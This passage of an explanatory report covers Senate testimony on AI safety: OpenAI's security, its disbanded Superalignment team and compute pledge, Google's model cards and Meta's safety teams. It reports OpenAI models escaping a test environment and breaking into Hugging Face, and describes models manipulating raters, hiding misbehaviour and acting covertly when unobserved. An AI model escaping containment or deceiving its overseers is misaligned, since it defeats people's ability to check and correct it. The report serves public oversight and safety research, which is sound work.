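Restricting each project to cleared staff addresses the weakness Saunders described by reducing the number of people who can reach a model. It would not have prevented DeepSeek from training a model on the answers of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI accused it of doing, because that requires no access to the weights. The example of o1 suggests that OpenAI had started to restrict access before the hearing, possibly after Saunders left. If so, his account was accurate for his time there but partly out of date when he testified. The new rules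 also weaken oversight, since an employee who sees only one project can report problems only in that project.

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain its own models, which got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company announced new security protocols in August. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote in a letter to Altman that OpenAI's answers to his questions revealed "significant security errors" by the company and by the makers of software it relied on, including a poorly sealed test environment (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. The incident has no direct bearing on theft by employees, but it shows that OpenAI could still misjudge its own controls two years after Saunders warned the Senate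 about them.

### What the Superalignment team was for

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had no way of steering or controlling an AI much smarter than people, and it gave the team four years to find one.

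Developers still largely rely on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Saunders described this to the senators as rewarding systems "when they appear to be doing the right thing". The method works as long as the raters can tell good work from work that only looks good.

Saunders named two ways that could stop being true. A capable system might find new ways to manipulate its supervisors, for instance by producing work that looks right to people who cannot check it. They would reward that work, and training would make the system better at producing it. Or a system might hide its misbehaviour until the developer had released it. During training, raters would give it the same marks as an honest system, so collecting more ratings would not help. OpenAI had accepted the core of this argument in 2023, when it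 wrote that people would be unable to supervise much smarter systems reliably. It added in a footnote that its methods also assumed a model could not detect and undermine its supervision during training.

Some evidence on both points has emerged since. Trial users had liked the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, a mild case of people rewarding the wrong thing. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, reported on covert behaviour in several models, such as secretly breaking a rule. OpenAI's o3 behaved covertly in 13 per cent of tests, and in 0.4 per cent after extra training. But models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Saunders had warned of this problem, though the tests showed a much weaker form of it than he feared.

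The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and run it at very large scale. It would first have to train that system to do work people could not easily judge, partly by having other AI models help with the judging. It would then use automated searches to look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's inner workings. To test this process, the researchers would deliberately train badly behaved models and see whether their methods could detect the problems.

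All of this takes a great deal of computing power. In December 2023 the team published one substantial result. The researchers used a model of roughly GPT-2's ability to label training examples for GPT-4. GPT-4 trained on those labels did better than the weaker model, though not as well as a version trained on correct labels. The experiment was a modest start on the question of whether people could one day supervise something smarter than themselves.

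### The promise of 20 per cent

When OpenAI announced the team, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount," as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later, OpenAI had disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team got far less in the company's quarterly budgets and that its superiors routinely refused its requests for more computing between budgets. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither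 they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune. In a report summarised by OODA Loop, a team member also said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing.

Saunders told the senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He saw the shortage firsthand until February 2024, but he was outside the company when he learned of the team's end in May. Leike had said much the same publicly when he resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. Kahn's anonymous sources may have included Saunders, so the testimony may not be fully independent of Kahn's report.

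The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said that it grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever had voted to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, the crisis explains less of it, and OpenAI had been treating the team this way since soon after announcing it.

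### What OpenAI told the senators

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what share it was dedicating. They also asked how OpenAI protected its models from theft and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity.

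Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would keep its promise on computing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the company had committed at least 20 per cent of the computing it had then secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and had always meant this for safety work across the company rather than for one team. Altman said the same in a post on X that NDTV covered. Kwon also pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee and promised not to enforce most non-disparagement agreements. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports that he cited more than 100 outside experts who had helped to assess GPT-4o. In May the company had counted more than 70. He does not seem to have said whether employees had complained about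 cybersecurity.

The two sides were not counting the same thing.

| Who | A fifth of what | To be spent on | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Computing secured by then | Superintelligence alignment, mainly but not only by the new team | July 2027 |
| Kahn's sources, May 2024 | Computing secured by July 2023 | The Superalignment team | Nobody told them |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | All of OpenAI's computing | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
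| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | "A multi-year period" |

The base for the 20 per cent matters because OpenAI's computing has grown so fast. Suppose it had secured 100 units by July 2023 and a total of 1,000 by July 2027. Twenty units, or 2 per cent of the total, would keep the promise as OpenAI worded it. The senators, who asked about a fifth of everything, would expect 200. Kwon's answer sounded like a yes to their question, but it covered only the smaller commitment.

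The timing was equally vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing in its first ten months without breaking its promise. The reports therefore show that OpenAI left the team badly short of computing power, but not that it broke the literal promise, which runs until the summer of 2027.

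Kwon was partly right about who was meant to benefit. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote in the same passage that it expected many teams to contribute. His description of the purpose is harder to defend. The 2023 pledge covered the control of superintelligent systems, and OpenAI had described the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate, additional work. By July 2024 the company was promising the computing to "AI safety" in general, so it could count work on existing products that it would have done anyway. OpenAI's 2025 update on its commitments gave no figure for its spending under either promise, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept them.

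### The departures, and what the senators asked about them

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that the company would fold their work into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised to raise the company's safety work to match each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on theoretical work on future ones.

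That is a defensible research strategy, since researchers can run experiments on models that exist. But it moves effort away from the case OpenAI created the team to address, in which a system is good enough to fool the people testing it.

Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left by late August, including co-founder John Schulman, who joined Leike at the rival developer Anthropic. Fortune later reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by then.

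At the hearing, only Blumenthal asked about the departures. He read part of Leike's resignation statement, in which Leike said that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models and that he doubted it was on course to do so. Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether they agreed. Saunders did, and said Leike had managed him for much of his time at the company. He listed problems that OpenAI had yet to solve, starting with theft and ending with systems smarter than their supervisors. Margaret Mitchell also agreed. She said that companies find it useful to tell senators they have safety teams, but usually leave those teams out of critical decisions.

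Saunders was the only person in the room who could have compared the company's answer with the computing power the team actually had. Nobody asked him how much the team had requested or received, or what he thought of Kwon's letter, which was then seven weeks old.

### The teams that came after

OpenAI has closed at least two more teams with related work since the hearing. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, wrote as he was leaving that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready, and neither was the world. OpenAI moved his colleagues to other teams.

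In September 2024, days after the hearing, Altman announced a new post, head of mission alignment, for the researcher Joshua Achiam. Achiam's small team worked on keeping the company to its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team too and reassigned its members, while Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. Neither team did the technical research that Superalignment had done, so these closures are weak evidence that OpenAI had given up on alignment and better evidence that teams with a broad remit and no product do not last long there.

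OpenAI says it has spread the work across several teams. In its 2025 update, it described a preparedness team to forecast and measure dangerous capabilities, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform teams to watch for misuse. It also pointed to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The alignment researchers were still looking for methods that would keep working as models improve, so that research continued after the alignment team was disbanded. But OpenAI named no team devoted to superintelligence and no share of computing set aside for one.

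OpenAI has since come closer to building the kind of automated researcher that the Superalignment team wanted. However, its automated research intern and the full AI researcher it plans for 2028 are meant to speed up AI research in general, while Sutskever and Leike had wanted theirs to work on alignment first.

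## Google's review of its own models

Margaret Mitchell told the subcommittee how Google and similar companies ordinarily work, whereas the OpenAI witnesses, Toner and Saunders, described particular events, such as a release without approval or a team that ran short of computing power. She named no model that Google had released carelessly and no rule that it had broken, and in her written statement she credited its executives' "kindness and support" when she started her Ethical AI team. No senator asked her about a particular Google product. As a result, nobody can check her account against a release date. A more recent Google insider, Alex Turner, testified to lawmakers in autumn 2026. He was a researcher from Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models.

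But Mitchell also helped devise the model card, a short public document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. Google still publishes model cards for its Gemini models, so readers can judge the company's conduct since she left by a standard she helped create.

### Launches and foresight

Mitchell dated her concern to 2015, when she was at Microsoft building software that described pictures. She gave it a photo album of a huge oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people, and the software commented on how great it was. Its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks. Mitchell wrote that she saw then how easily developers overlooked the link between what they were building and the harm it could do.

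She joined Google the next year to work on that link, and found that the company's promotions and raises worked against this by pushing staff to launch as much as possible. Engineers can cite a product launch in a performance review, but not a scandal they prevented, because it never happened. Hendrix records that in the second round of questions, Mitchell added that people who work on safety are promoted more slowly, so fewer of them reach the senior posts from which they could change what the company rewards.

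Her information about companies other than Google came from friends who worked there, though Harris made a similar claim about Meta, and Saunders about OpenAI. None of the three gave figures. A company could test the claim by comparing how fast it promotes safety staff and product staff, but no senator asked for that comparison.

Mitchell's remedy was to have developers anticipate a system's uses and effects in writing. Her written statement includes a chart that lists users and affected people, both intended and unintended, against the settings in which they might encounter the system. For a tool that describes photographs, the developer would have to consider stalkers as well as blind users, and the people in the pictures as well as the user. She recommended that regulators have developers and auditors complete the chart for high-impact systems.

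### What goes into a model

Mitchell also told the senators that nobody has a good science of how training data shapes a model's behaviour. She compared AI development to baking without recipes. A cook knows roughly what another egg will do to a cake, but AI developers use as much data as they can get and find out afterwards how the model behaves. She wanted researchers to vary the data under controlled conditions, repeat the tests as models grow, and use the results to predict how the next model will behave. She proposed that the government fund some of this research and require companies to document their data. Companies that could not publish the details would show them to independent parties bound to secrecy.

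Mitchell argued that this would help with both everyday and catastrophic harms, since a model is most likely to do something dangerous when its training data contains something similar. The argument is strong for imitation, since a model trained on pictures of children can probably produce them. It is weaker for her other example, a system that activates weapons while lying about it. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things unlike anything in their data. Developers also now train models such as OpenAI's o1 partly by trial and error, rewarding whatever solves the problem, and this can lead a model to a strategy that nobody wrote down. A full account of the data would then explain only part of the model's behaviour.

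Developers often do not know what is in their data. Senator Blumenthal cited a Stanford finding that data sets used to train AI contained thousands of known images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell replied that she had invented methods for finding problem content in data sets, but the industry had shown no interest. She said the law was also an obstacle, because searching for such images can itself be a crime. She suggested that the government help Common Crawl, an organisation whose copies of the web are used in many training sets, to check its data before releasing it. Harris said that Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, was still hosting versions of an image generator trained on abuse images. Mitchell said she had not known.

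### Model cards

Since Google rewarded launches, Mitchell looked for a way to turn ethical practice into something a team could launch. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that a document of one or two pages accompany every released model. They took part of the idea from the warning labels on food and toys. A card should cover:

- who built the model, when, and which version it is;
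- its intended uses and users, and the uses it is unsuited to;
- the groups of people, equipment and conditions across which its performance may vary;
- the measures of performance, and why the developer chose them;
- the data used to test it and, where possible, to train it;
- the results, for each group and for combinations of groups;
- ethical considerations, caveats and recommendations.

The results by group matter most, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 900 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 100 of darker-skinned people. If it gets 98 per cent of the first group right and 68 per cent of the second, its overall score is 95 per cent. Results for single groups can likewise hide a failure in a combination of groups. Mitchell and colleagues cited a 1976 lawsuit in which judges found that General Motors could not have discriminated against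 Black women, since it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men in the factories.

The choice of measure also matters. In her Senate statement, Mitchell gave the example of software that looks for cancer in women. A developer worried about missed cancers should report how many of the real cases the software finds, which is different from how many of its alarms are correct.

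A company writes its own model card, and the 2018 proposal let it withhold proprietary details. Mitchell asked the Senate to go further and require large companies to document each stage from data collection to release, in a form outsiders could audit. She thought the law should specify what developers must demonstrate, such as fair treatment of different groups, and let them choose the method. A ban on a particular method, like inferring people's gender, might stop a developer from checking whether its model discriminates by gender.

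The original template fits today's chatbots poorly. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer format, points out that the template predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. A smile detector, one of the two examples in the 2018 paper, has a handful of uses, but people use Gemini for almost anything. Mitchell's 2024 statement partly addresses this problem by adding adversarial testing and an assessment of the model's effects on society.

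### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Mitchell told the senators that her work on foresight had led her to co-write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. She did not mention that the paper had set off the dispute in which she lost her job, and the senators did not ask about it.

The paper's four named authors included Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Mitchell. They warned that ever larger models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from text that nobody had examined, and produced fluent sentences that readers would mistake for understanding. In late 2020 Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had submitted it for internal review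 a day before the deadline. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Mitchell protested publicly. Google locked her out of her work account in January 2021 and fired her in February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules, including by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. According to press reports at the time, she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

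Both accounts of what Mitchell did may be true, since gathering evidence could have meant copying documents. They conflict over Google's motive, and the company has not published what its investigation found. The paper appeared in March 2021 with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors. Resentment over the dispute could have influenced Mitchell's testimony, though there is little sign of it in what she said. The dispute also fits her wider claim about who gets a say, because Google's managers used internal review to try to keep the company's name off criticism of a technology it was developing.

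### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023, Google voluntarily committed to report on every major public release more powerful than existing models. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Much of this information belongs in a model card. Google made similar promises under a G7 code later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

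On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone free of charge, without a model card. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch the company regarded the release as "experimental". A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the company had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. At the Seoul summit, Google had promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models.

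Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the six-page card "meager". Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments, and that a detailed technical report would follow when it released the final version. In the April card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but it removed that sentence from the introduction when it updated the card on 9 May.

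The complaint continued into August, when British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over a "minimal" model card that lacked substantive detail on outside evaluations. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Journalists had asked about this in April, and the company took five months to answer plainly.

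Google could argue that it technically kept its 2023 promise, which set no deadline. "Experimental" was a weak excuse for a model that Google offered to the whole public and advertised as its most capable. Mitchell's standard calls for the card to accompany the release. By that standard, Google's card was three weeks late, and it was thin when it came out. OpenAI was slower a year earlier, taking nearly three months to publish its system card for GPT-4o.

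### Google's record since

Google has published model cards much more punctually for its later models. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, has 16 entries dated 2026 in its Gemini section. Most of the dates mark the latest update, so a card may have come out before its listed date but not after it. If the listed date is the model's release date, the card was out on time.

| Model | First release | Card | Separate safety report |
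|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Promised for later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | By 18 November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | By 2 September 2026 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, restricted | By 13 October 2026 | October 2026 |

The documents have also grown. Google DeepMind said its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gave more essential information than earlier cards. Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks from weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory look at models that pursue aims of their own.

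Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a group of "trusted cyber defenders", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on whether the model behaves differently when it notices a test and on independent outside testing, about which the company had said little in 2025.

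Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes as thezvi, reviewed both documents in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He approved of the split between a 14-page card and a 217-page report, but often could not tell what the report's scores meant. He also complained that Google compared Argon with one older model on some measures and with another on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. The card reports that the adversarial test results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but not by how much. By his account, Argon's intended uses amount to everything that benefits from more intelligence. Mitchell had warned the senators about such vague descriptions, writing that people who call a system "general" are simply not specifying its tasks.

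Google is not the only developer whose published results are hard for outsiders to interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and reveals systematic gaps in how developers report them. Google now publishes its documents on time, and they are far longer than six pages, but readers still depend on the company's choice of comparisons.

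### Whether the law requires a card

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, no American law required a model card, so the company had at most broken a voluntary promise. Congress had still passed no such law by October 2026. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release one, and a model card counts if it contains the required information. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report need not include results for different groups of people, which Mitchell and her colleagues had made central to the model card. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to publish a summary of their training data.

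## Meta's safety teams and its internal research

David Evan Harris's main evidence about Meta was that both safety teams he had worked on there, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI, no longer existed. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops the Llama AI models. On the two teams, Harris had helped to fight election interference, protect public figures and drive research on ethical AI. He brought no internal documents to the hearing, and his appendices contained only public material.

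Three more former employees testified to the Senate about Meta in 2025, and they did bring internal documents. Most of their testimony was about Meta's conduct as a social media company, and only a small part was about AI safety.

### How the two teams ended

Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team in December 2020, a month after the presidential election. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the team, gave Congress a large collection of internal documents in 2021. She said the company had relaxed too soon, weeks before a mob attacked the Capitol. Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, answered that the company had merged the team into a larger one so that methods developed for elections could serve other purposes.

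In November 2023, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others to the group that runs Meta's AI infrastructure. A Meta spokesperson said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had reduced the team to a shell.

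Meta gave much the same answer both times, saying it had reassigned the teams' members and was continuing their work. Harris's statement is still correct because the teams are gone, but he offered no evidence about what their members did next. Meta's arrangement has an advantage, since safety researchers inside a product group can influence a design early, but they also answer to managers whose launches they might delay. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it closed its Superalignment team six months later.

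Harris had also written that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically". Blumenthal asked whether that was true of every company. According to Hendrix, Harris cited a study by the advocacy group Free Press on how social networks had cut staff and retreated from policies meant to protect elections. He added that Elon Musk had reportedly let go of 81 per cent of Twitter's staff. Harris had worked at Meta but knew the other companies mostly from reading about them. Meta's later actions support his point about policies. In January 2025 the company announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech.

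### Why Harris expected self-regulation to fail

Harris called voluntary self-regulation "a myth", and his main example came from his own time at Facebook. In 2018 the company set out to make time on its platforms "time well spent" by showing people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. Nothing obliged its competitors to do the same. TikTok offered the viral videos instead and took users from Facebook. Facebook and Instagram have since tried to win them back with Reels, which Harris described as essentially the same videos Facebook had tried to reduce.

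The argument holds even if no one at TikTok or Facebook is unusually careless. A company that gives up a popular but harmful product loses money, while users can still get the product elsewhere. Because the company is losing money without stopping the harm, it eventually offers the product again. A law that applies to every company removes the advantage of carelessness.

The argument is stronger than the Facebook example. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used Haugen's documents to report that Facebook's own researchers thought the 2018 change had made the platform an angrier place, because it rewarded posts that provoked comments. It is therefore doubtful that Facebook was acting responsibly against its own interests. TikTok also had strengths such as a very good recommendation system, and might have grown as fast even if Facebook had kept its viral videos.

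A better example, which Harris did not discuss at the hearing, was a *New York Times* article in the appendices to his written statement. It described Google's reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google had similar technology but had held it back, partly because it made mistakes and could produce prejudiced answers. Within nine days its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. On 12 December its top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a meeting of the executives who reviewed new technology that approvals would go through a "green lane". One question for the meeting was what else Google needed to approve products faster. Jen Gennai, who ran responsible innovation at the company, remembered a compromise in which Google would limit the release and call the chatbot an experiment, so that it did not have to be perfect. A Google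 spokeswoman told the newspaper that the executives' group had no power to decide how the company released products.

Here a rival's release directly changed how a company reviewed its own release, as Harris's theory predicts. In 2025, Google again used the word "experimental" to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card.

Harris's other illustration was a story he said people told inside at least two of the biggest technology companies. In the story, the companies are running from a bear, which stands for senators and other regulators, and the bear eats only the slowest runner. The lesson is that a company doesn't need to be safe as long as it can point to another company that is doing worse.

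Unlike the TikTok example, the bear story explains why companies might cut their safety teams at the same time. If each company aims to be slightly better than the worst, its target falls whenever the worst company gets worse. After Musk's cuts at Twitter, every other social network could dismiss some of its safety staff and still compare well with Twitter. Harris did not draw this connection, and nobody can check the story because he named neither the companies nor the people who told it.

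Harris then gave a counterexample, warning Blumenthal that he would not like it. The only company he had personally seen make progress in the previous two years was TikTok, the same company that had filled the gap in 2018. It had hired many of the people other companies had let go. This is better evidence that legal pressure works than that companies regulate themselves, because TikTok had a strong reason to reassure American lawmakers. Many of them wanted to ban it because of its Chinese owner, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that required the owner to sell the app or see it banned.

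Harris made the same point about the voluntary commitments on AI, on which he saw very little clear progress. In its reply to Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, Meta described itself as a proud signatory of the White House commitments and of a 2024 industry accord on deceptive AI in elections. It also said it was working to detect and label AI-generated media. Signing does not show that a company has kept its promises, though Harris had not named any broken ones.

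In his written statement, Harris quoted the heads of most of the largest AI companies calling publicly for regulation, including Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. But he warned the senators that he had repeatedly seen the industry's lobbyists arrive at the last minute and change each "shall" in a bill to "may", so that a company could support the law without having to follow it.

A day later, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, testified about elections before the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said that Meta was committed to free expression and that more than three billion people used its apps every day (Clegg, 2024, *Testimony of Nick Clegg*). Because Harris and Clegg testified before different committees, no senator could question Clegg about Harris's account with both men present.

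### The witnesses of 2025

Two Senate subcommittees heard testimony from former Meta staff the following year. The Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, chaired by Josh Hawley, held its hearing in April. The subcommittee that had questioned Harris, now chaired by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, held one in September. All three witnesses across the two hearings testified under oath.

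| Witness | Role at Meta | Main subject | What bears on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, 9 April 2025 | Director of global public policy, 2011 to 2017 | Dealings with the Chinese government | AI briefings for Chinese officials; Chinese use of Llama |
| Jason Sattizahn, 9 September 2025 | Researcher, 2018 to 2024 | Research on harm to users, especially in virtual reality | His opinion of Meta's chatbots |
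| Cayce Savage, 9 September 2025 | Researcher, 2019 to 2023 | Research on children in virtual reality | Her opinion of Meta's chatbots |

### Wynn-Williams on China

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, testified that Facebook had courted the Chinese government for years in the hope of entering the Chinese market. She said that it built censorship tools, let Chinese officials test them and was prepared to store user data in China, where the authorities could access it. PBS's *Former Facebook exec tells Senate committee company undermined national security with China* (2025) quotes her written testimony, in which she accused executives of lying about these dealings to employees, shareholders, Congress and the public.

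Documents supported much of this. Hawley displayed several of them, according to the transcript from Hendrix's outlet, Tech Policy Press. In one set of meeting notes, a Chinese official asks Facebook to deal with the page of Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident living in the United States. In an internal chat, engineers discuss blocking for China whatever its government already blocked, and one calls this a "good way to build trust". In another message, an employee reports that Facebook will agree to give the Chinese government access to the data of Chinese users, including those in Hong Kong.

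The papers are strong evidence of what Facebook was willing to do, and they conflict with what it told Congress. Facebook's general counsel testified in 2017 that the Chinese government had not pressured the company over Guo's account and that the company had handled it through regular procedures. The notes show that an official made a request, but they do not prove that the request caused the ban or that the general counsel knew of it.

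The claim about Americans' data is more tentative. When Hawley asked whether Facebook had compromised it, Wynn-Williams said the company had considered placing servers in China that would hold American and Chinese data together. She said the Chinese government could "potentially" have accessed the American data through those servers. But Facebook never opened its social network in mainland China, so the risk was hypothetical.

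Meta denied the testimony as a whole. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who called it "divorced from reality", and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reports that the company called the claims false. Meta also said that it did not operate its services in China. Wynn-Williams called that a lie and pointed to an $18 billion business there. Meta does not offer Facebook to people in China, and it earns that money mainly from Chinese companies that advertise to people in other countries.

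### The AI claims in her testimony

Wynn-Williams said that Facebook began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on AI and other new technologies in 2015 to help China outcompete American companies. She offered the senators the documents in which Facebook set out its "value proposition". One selling point was that China would no longer have to rely on firms such as Cisco and IBM. She said the briefings covered subjects including facial recognition, photo tagging and data centre design.

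She was much less specific about AI itself. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the full committee, asked what technology Meta had provided, and Hawley asked whether it had briefed officials on AI once or regularly. She told both that this was a good subject for the committee to investigate. Her testimony is reasonable evidence that the briefings took place, but it gives little indication of what Chinese officials learned from them.

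She then drew "a straight line" from the briefings to China's development of military AI. She seems to have been referring to a Reuters report from late 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military model on Llama. In response to the report, Meta stressed how much China was investing in AI and how many American and Chinese open models were available.

The link Wynn-Williams drew between Facebook's briefings for Chinese officials and Chinese military researchers' use of Llama is weak. She left the company in 2017, and Meta released the first Llama model in 2023. Anyone can download the weights of Llama models, so the researchers did not need a briefing from Facebook engineers. Her claim that Llama partly powers DeepSeek's models is partly right, since DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Llama but trained its main ones itself. When asked about both claims, she cited press reports.

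The safety concern here is real, and Harris had raised it seven months earlier. Meta's licence for Llama prohibits military use, but the company cannot enforce that rule against a foreign army that already has the weights. The problem results from Meta's decision to release the weights, and does not depend on any contact between Facebook staff and Chinese officials.

### The order against her

Wynn-Williams testified despite a legal order. In March 2025 she had published a memoir, *Careless People*, which Meta called a mixture of old claims and "false accusations about our executives". Meta took the dispute to a private arbitrator, as their contract allowed. The arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or speaking out, under a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. She said the order was so broad that it stopped her from talking to members of Congress, and that Meta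 was claiming hundreds of millions of dollars from her. Grassley, citing her lawyers, said she faced a $50,000 fine for each disparaging remark.

*Hawley Hosts Facebook Whistleblower, Exposes Company’s Stunning Complicity with China* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, goes further, relaying his claim that Meta had forced courts to order the book off the shelves. But the arbitrator's order applied to Wynn-Williams, and her publisher kept selling the book.

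The case shows that a company can enforce a non-disparagement agreement years after an employee signs it. In 2024, under pressure from the press and senators, OpenAI promised not to enforce most of its agreements, but Meta enforced one against a witness who had information about its dealings with a foreign government. The order did not stop her from testifying, and the attention it drew probably increased sales of her book.

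The day after the hearing, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to testify at a second one (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Blumenthal had already opened an inquiry with Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, and demanded Meta's documents on China. Senators also sent Wynn-Williams written questions. Cory Booker of New Jersey introduced his by writing that the problems in her book echoed concerns that many committee members had held for years (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025).

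### Research on children in virtual reality

Sattizahn and Savage testified about child safety on Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets, through which users meet as animated figures and talk to one another. They did not testify about AI, but their account is relevant to the other testimony because AI companies also rely on their own staff to find out whether their products are dangerous, and senators and the public see only the results that the companies publish.

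According to Sattizahn, Meta changed its methods after Haugen's disclosures in 2021. Her documents had included internal research on the harm Instagram did to teenagers, and he believed that Meta had set out to avoid creating more evidence of that kind. He described controls at each stage of a study:

- Before it began, lawyers limited the topics, the questions and the methods.
- While it was under way, outside contractors collected the data, so that Meta could have anything too sensitive erased before it reached the company.
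- Afterwards, lawyers told researchers which lines and slides to remove from the report.

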